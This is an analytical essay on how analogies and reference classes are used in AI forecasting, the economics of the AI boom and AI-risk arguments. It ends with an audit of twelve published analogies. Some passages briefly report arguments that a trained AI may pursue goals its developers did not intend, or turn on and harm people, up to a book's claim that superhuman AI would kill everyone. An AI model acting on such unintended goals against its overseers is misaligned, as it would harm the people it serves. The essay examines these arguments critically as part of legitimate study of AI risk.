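A forecaster could be quite wrong about how much computation a brain does and still get a useful date, but needed a more accurate estimate of the growth rate in effective compute. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the best AI in 2020. Reaching that level takes about 22 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and about 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. If the trillion is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate.

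Cotra's biological estimates differed by far more than a factor of ten. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, so using only the most plausible estimate, based on the human brain, would have given almost the same date. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

The best-known critics were each partly right. Yudkowsky distrusted the biological estimates and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, but he was probably right that the 2050s were too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that such a complicated model could really depend on one or two poorly known numbers. He mainly meant the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

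John Crox, another reviewer, put Epoch's growth figures into a related model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023, and the model's estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. So the structure of these models may be more useful than the dates they originally gave. Whether AGI arrives around 2030 will help test this.

### Railways, the dot-com years and AI spending

People who compare AI spending with the railway boom or the dot-com years usually point to its size, the expensive infrastructure built ahead of demand, and soaring share prices. They often expect the AI boom to end in a crash.

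The comparison of size is well founded. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, already more than in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned projects would require an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms.

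Comparing the data-centre boom with the railways on size alone is a poor guide to its effect on output, because it leaves out the most important factor, the share of spending that goes on imports. Furman, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, found that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was about 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but roughly three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, which don't add to American output, leaving about 0.3% of GDP in extra domestic spending.

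The boom and the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, had together raised GDP by about 0.6%. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains are beginning, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

The forecast of a crash is harder to judge, because nobody can refute a claim that something is a "bubble" until the forecaster gives a date and says how far prices have to fall. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI experts predict what will happen in 2026*, published in late 2025, one contributor expected spending on data centres to continue in 2026 but thought it looked like "a very speculative bubble". The spending did continue, and in November 2026 Furman still described both the construction and the share prices as booming.

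The similarity between AI and earlier booms has also changed over time. Large technology companies used to pay for most of their data centres from their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that spending by five of them, including Microsoft and Amazon, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to a projected $800 billion or more in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and debt. An analyst who dismissed the comparison in 2024 because AI companies weren't borrowing much would have had to reconsider by 2026.

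Railway track and optical fibre can stay useful long after the companies that laid them have gone bankrupt, but about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI site is computing equipment, which can become obsolete quickly. A crash in AI might therefore leave less useful infrastructure behind.

In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, without a recession. This may be too optimistic. In *What If?*, a page about the same simulations, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. If lenders lost heavily on data centres, the damage would spread through the financial system.

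Even if we correctly forecast a crash, we wouldn't know how useful AI will become. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but people kept finding new uses for the internet. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls this as a famous mistake. Krugman thought the internet's growth would slow because most people have nothing to say to each other. That would have been a sensible argument about a better fax machine, but businesses also used the internet to reorganise their supply chains and find customers.

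### Three source cases at once

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the past fifty years of computing. Each comparison leads to different expectations:

| Source case | Main features matched | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Civilian and military uses, irreversible harm | Catastrophes are possible, so governments need strict safety rules |
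| Industrial Revolution | Automation across the economy, falling costs | Long-run growth, but painful job losses first |
| Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones | Falling costs, growing numbers of users | Wide access, a few dominant producers and less privacy |

Makrehchi considers the three comparisons complementary, and a government could sensibly prepare for all of them. But they would lead to different forecasts of what AI will do in the next ten years. A reader who chose the nuclear comparison might expect a disaster, while one who chose computing might expect cheaper and better software. Using all three avoids the choice but doesn't show how likely each outcome is, and almost anything that happens to AI will then seem to confirm one of them.

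Makrehchi also lists seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and observes that societies eventually absorbed them all. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because such a list can only include upheavals that at least one society survived.

The most useful part for a forecaster is a set of five tests of whether AI is following the usual pattern. One is whether simple trends keep predicting how well AI models perform. Another is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Forecasters can use both tests without deciding which past technology AI most resembles, though both would need exact thresholds to settle a disagreement.

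### Close matches, mechanisms or trends?

In these examples, the best forecasts of capability came from extending measured trends. Cotra's model went wrong mainly where she set a trend too low, while the insect comparisons had no agreed measure to extend. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, is another example. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate".

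They also say that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which Kokotajlo has conceded. For forecasting economic effects, identifying one relevant mechanism has been more useful than extending a trend or finding a close match. The need to reorganise work helps explain why so many firms can use AI with so little effect on productivity. Imports explain why so much spending has added so little to American output. A forecaster who extended the rapid growth in users or spending would have overestimated both effects.

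Forecasts based on close overall resemblance have done worst, but a few selected cases can't show whether this holds generally. People tend to remember forecasts that were famous or badly wrong, and several of the forecasts considered here can't be judged yet. The categories also overlap. Cotra's forecast combined trends with a comparison to the brain, and Narayanan and Kapoor drew their mechanism from a past case.

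A fair test would need many more forecasts. Suppose forecasts based on a mechanism come true 70% of the time and those based on a close match 50%. Researchers would need about ninety of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would also have to collect the forecasts before the outcomes were known, each with a date and a stated measure of success.

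## How often do AI strategy arguments leave the choice of features open?

No study seems to have measured how often writers justify the features they picked, or how often a different, equally reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion. Researchers have collected and sorted the things people compare AI with, and these collections show how many comparisons are available to writers.

### What researchers have counted

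The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups. Each analogy draws policymakers' attention to different problems:

| What the group describes | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box | Nobody can explain or fully control the system |
| How AI works | Autocomplete on steroids | Bias, and basic limits on what AI can do |
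| How people relate to AI | An animal | Who is liable for its actions, and whether it deserves protection |
| How people use AI | Nuclear weapons | Races between states, and the spread of the technology |
| Side effects of AI | A toxin in society | Unreliable information online |

The choice of analogy can affect who wins in court. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare training to an art inspector taking every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests that copyright law may not forbid the training.

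The effect may be weaker outside court. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more law and order, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. But most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

Maas thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair for most of the 55 analogies, which highlight concerns for policymakers without predicting anything. Only a few, such as nuclear weapons and electricity, are past cases with known outcomes, and a forecast about AI based on one of those can be wrong.

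Other researchers have counted far more comparisons, mostly made by the general public. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their metaphors for AI. The answers ranged from a brain to a wolf in sheep's clothing. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, the published version covers more than 12,000 metaphors from one year. The overview found no academic study of the metaphors used in debates about AI safety.

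Counts from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers often invent new categories for each study and identify themes subjectively. To address this, Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, derived 49 standard categories from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. Even perfect categories would show only which comparisons people make, not whether they give good reasons for them. Hatz comes closest to measuring this, but doesn't say how many authors connect the similarities they name with their conclusions.

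### Saying why a case was chosen

Some authors acknowledge that they had a choice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying on nuclear arms control: the dangers are comparable, hostile superpowers built trust and checked each other's compliance, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. It names chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards as alternatives but omits them because using several frameworks "would fragment our argument".

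This is more candid than presenting the nuclear case as the obvious one. But the second reason depends partly on the case's outcome. Studying a success is a good way to learn how rivals can check an agreement, but a case chosen because it succeeded can't show how likely rivals are to succeed with AI.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) makes the choice of historical comparison depend on what AI turns out to be like. If AI poses little risk, the internet may be a suitable model for governing it. If AI is both dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be a better model, and policymakers should be cautious about copying the rules for encryption. A reader who disagrees with Vermeer about how dangerous AI is can see which comparison to use instead.

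A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, sometimes relies on a similar system's record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a new diagnostic tool that shares its model architecture and data checks with one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe too. The paper warns that such arguments need carefully justified conditions of similarity. In this example, the inference fails if the new interface leads doctors to misread the results.

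### Barnett's complaint

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that most analogies about AI risk are misleading. He accepted that an analogy can explain an idea or give people a picture to keep in mind, but he objected that people then treat the picture as an argument and believe that somebody has a credible model of how AI will behave when nobody does. He quoted ten examples, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a superior alien species that we invite to be our slaves, and the journalist Ezra Klein's comparison of programmers to people casting spells without knowing what they will summon.

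Barnett also thought that people pick analogies for the image they evoke. In an interview, Ajeya Cotra compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. Developers select for good behaviour when they train AI, and breeders have done the same with dogs for many generations, but hardly anybody breeds chimpanzees this way.

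One reply was that the golden retriever is an even more selective choice than the chimpanzee, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and took a long time over each. Neither side said how many species people have seriously tried to domesticate or how often they succeeded, which we would need to know to settle this. Even then, those figures might be irrelevant to AI.

Barnett made a similar objection to an argument by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people don't make that their main goal, so Soares expects that training may also fail to give an AI the goals its developers want. Barnett suggested comparing AI training with what a person learns within one lifetime instead. He cited Quintin Pope, who points out that people alive today learned from their own rewards and experiences in the modern environment,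 and weren't trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to this one. On Pope's account, differences between ancient and modern behaviour are differences between two separate training runs, so they don't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new environment.

Barnett would still accept an analogy as one example in a reference class if its author had looked for all the relevant examples, not just those that suited the argument. This condition is close to the rule that forecasters should choose their cases before looking at the outcomes.

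### Can anyone do without analogies?

Some respondents thought Barnett was asking for something impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter holds that people can't think about anything without analogies, and Barnett himself had written that AIs will be "born directly into our society", which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled that passage a picture, not an argument, and that he objected only to arguments that depend on analogies.

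Readers can check whether an argument depends on an analogy by trying to restate the argument without it. A researcher who said he rarely needed analogies heard that an essay of his was full of them. He replied that he could restate every one in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. If an author can do that, the analogy is only shorthand for an argument that readers can examine directly. If nothing remains without the analogy, the argument depended on it.

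Barnett had also accused people who worry about AI of double standards, because they readily criticise comparisons with toasters or Google Maps but not their own analogies. Respondents answered that everybody rejects analogies they consider bad, and that people can use some analogies without accepting all of them. This is true, but it doesn't show that people who worry about AI judge their own analogies as strictly as those they reject. Another respondent admitted that people probably don't, because they have limited time and spend it criticising bad arguments for conclusions they reject.

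One defence of comparing AI to aliens was that the comparison is unlikely to make people overconfident, because it suggests we have no idea what AI will do. On this view, comparing future AI to today's language models is riskier, because people may assume that familiar patterns will continue. Barnett replied that "alien" brings to mind a quite definite creature, one that shares no history or concepts with us and perhaps wants to exterminate us. Today's AI learned from human writing, so he thinks it is an open question whether future AI will resemble such a creature.

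The most practical suggestion was to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why AI is more like one than the other. This helps only if an opponent would choose that rival. Cotra did some of this pairing in her interview with Rob Wiblin. When he raised the idea that AI is a tool like Google Maps, she answered that people write the code for Google Maps but don't write an AI's behaviour in the same way. Barnett thought this was too easy a rival, since few well-informed optimists still think of AI that way.

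Barnett later made a similar complaint about a whole book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) says that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that the book offers vague theory where readers would expect evidence. One reader objected that the paper treated empirical evidence as the only kind that counts. A theoretical argument can be good evidence, but a parable can only make it clearer. The number of parables in the book therefore doesn't show how strong the theory is without them.

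### Is AI like a disease?

David Manheim examines one comparison in detail in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Researchers often compare dangerous AI with dangerous pathogens, and the comparison has directly inspired some policies. Manheim thinks three differences matter more than the similarities:

| | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can attack | Bodies, which change little and have evolved defences | Computers, infrastructure, economies and politics as well as bodies |
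| Ways to reduce the harm | Well-funded health systems, decades of work on laboratory accidents, a ban on biological weapons | Mostly theoretical, with few people and little money |
| Standards | Mandatory disease reporting and clear rules for laboratories | No agreement on what to report or to whom |

One commenter pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that those hosts are fairly stable targets too. Another doubted that scientists understand the immune system very well, since they still need tests and trials to learn whether a new vaccine will make the body attack itself. Manheim replied that they at least have reliable tests, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without releasing it.

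A commenter named Steve raised a more basic objection, that Manheim seemed to be adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to get a general score. Steve asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different. They are very similar in anatomy, but may not be in their taste in films. Goodman's luggage example leads to the same conclusion, that a comparison is good or bad only for a particular purpose.

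Manheim agreed in principle but said many people do use the general comparison carelessly. He accepted that "often unhelpful" might have been a better title. He doesn't object to saying that AI is advancing exponentially and that Covid-19 showed the need to act early in such cases. He objects to the claim that AI should be regulated "the way biological pathogens are", because it leaves open which rules would carry over and why.

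This is a reasonable place to draw the line, and it makes Manheim's three differences less decisive than they look. All three suggest that AI is harder to control than disease. That is a reason to doubt that biosafety measures would be enough for AI, but not a reason to doubt that AI needs them. The lack of standards is also a fact about governments and companies rather than about AI. A country with no system for reporting AI accidents might study disease reporting because it needs one. Manheim says that the differences are a warning and don't rule out similar strategies.

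### Twelve analogies, five questions

A small audit can give a rough idea of how often such arguments leave the choice of features open. The sample includes Barnett's ten quotations, Cotra's chimpanzee comparison, and seven comparisons from another writer's survey of prominent AI analogies: aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) and nuclear fission.

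Five of these eighteen seem meant only to explain or to evoke a picture. They are Wiblin's comparison of future AI to an octopus that hasn't evolved yet, Norbert Wiener's to the sorcerer's apprentice, Geoffrey Hinton's to a nuclear war that everybody loses, Klein's to summoning, and a blogger's to the film *Terminator*. Aliens appear twice in the remaining thirteen, so counting them once leaves twelve.

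The audit checks whether the author names the shared features, connects them to the outcome, considers a rival case that turned out differently, and weighs the differences. Finally, it checks whether the conclusion would change if one feature or case were replaced with another defensible one. A question mark means "cannot tell".

| Comparison | Features named? | Connected with outcome? | Rival considered? | Differences weighed? | Would a swap change the conclusion? |
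|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens (Russell) | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes: AI learns from human writing |
| An actress playing a character (Yudkowsky) | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes: an AI may have no aims apart from its role |
| Human evolution (Soares) | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes: use learning within a lifetime |
| An engineered virus (Carlsmith) | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes: the strongest AI needs specialised chips to run |
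| Corporations (Cotra) | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| A young chimpanzee (Cotra) | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes: developers select for good behaviour, as dog breeders do |
| The brain (Cotra) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No: the human brain alone gives almost the same date |
| Climate change | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes: AI changes much faster than the climate |
| Electricity (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes: computing raised productivity sooner |
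| The Industrial Revolution (Hanson) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes: animal brains suggest a later date |
| The neocortex | Yes | No | ? | ? | Yes: AI can run without a human body |
| Nuclear fission (Ord) | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes: Fermi's graphite result stayed secret |

All twelve arguments name at least one feature, as we would expect of any comparison. Six clearly connect the features with the outcome. Four consider a rival and two weigh the differences, but the question marks mean that others may do so elsewhere. A single swap could change the conclusion in ten.

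The figure of ten is the least reliable of these numbers. Anybody with enough imagination can find a swap, and the table doesn't show how good each one is. For example, the chips in the virus row might stop mattering if people learned to run powerful AI on ordinary computers. The swaps also have different effects. In Hanson's case, the swap delays the next jump in growth but doesn't remove it.

A comparison can also do well on these questions and still lead to a poor forecast. Cotra's comparison with the brain has the only "no" in the last column, but her forecast was wrong mainly because it misjudged algorithmic progress, which is unrelated to the brain.

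### Getting the source case right

Two of the comparisons show that the five questions need a sixth, which is whether the author has described the source case correctly. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, another collection, makes the general point that opponents can attack an argument by analogy at several points, including its description of the source.

People who compare AI with the neocortex often say that this newer, more powerful part of the brain serves the older limbic system, which handles emotions and drives. They hope a more powerful AI could serve human goals in the same way. Modern neuroscience contradicts the theory behind this idea, which is that the brain evolved in layers, with the older ones in control. All vertebrates have similar brain parts, and complex behaviour comes from many regions working together. If the limbic system doesn't control the neocortex, the comparison gives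 no reason to expect people will control AI.

The story of Fermi's secret has a similar problem. Aschenbrenner credits the secret with pushing Germany towards heavy water, but Mark Walker's 1989 book, based on German records, gives a different account. The German physicist Hanle realised that impurities had spoiled his country's graphite measurements, and he told the army's weapons office how to make graphite that was pure enough. The office chose heavy water mainly because of the cost. If Walker is right, the secret was well kept but made little difference, so the story is poor evidence that secrecy can stop a rival's AI project.

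### What the audit can't show

Other people chose the twelve examples. Barnett was looking for analogies to criticise, and the other survey covers prominent ones, which may be unusually simple or unusually well argued. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for AI strategy as a whole.

One coder also made every decision, including which comparisons to set aside. Another coder might have treated Russell's sentence about aliens as an illustration too, because it came from a newspaper article for the general public.

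The ratings for six of the comparisons taken from quotations cover only the quoted words, usually a sentence or two from a much longer work or conversation. Soares may well have considered learning within a lifetime elsewhere. The climate change and neocortex comparisons have no single author, so their ratings apply to the general idea. The ratings for the brain, electricity, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear fission cover the main claims of a longer argument. Choosing a different author could have changed those rows, since Aschenbrenner and Ord draw opposing lessons from the same wartime project. The longer arguments did better on most questions, perhaps only because of their length.

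### What a proper study would need

Researchers would have to start with a list of arguments that were not chosen for their quality. Hatz's 43 works came from a systematic search, so they could supply the nuclear comparisons. Maas's 55 analogies could provide search terms for other comparisons. The researchers would then select arguments at random and read each one in full, using a written rule to exclude analogies that serve only as illustrations.

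*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work, is a good model for the coding. Human coders refined its categories by working through difficult cases in several languages, and each classification is supported by an excerpt from the speech. The study also records how a speaker describes AI separately from what the speaker wants to do about it. A study of analogies could separate features from conclusions in the same way to find authors who list the same features but reach opposite conclusions.

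At least two people should code each argument independently, and the researchers should report how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The raw rate of agreement isn't enough, because two people who each answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the answers.

The question about swaps needs special care because the answer depends heavily on who looks for them. The researchers could ask people who reject an argument's conclusion to propose swaps, then have others who don't know which conclusion each swap would support judge whether it is defensible. They could also test many combinations of features, as in a multiverse analysis, but that would be a lot of work for each argument.

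The sample would also have to be much larger. Six of the twelve arguments connect their features with the outcome, and even if the twelve had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about a hundred arguments.
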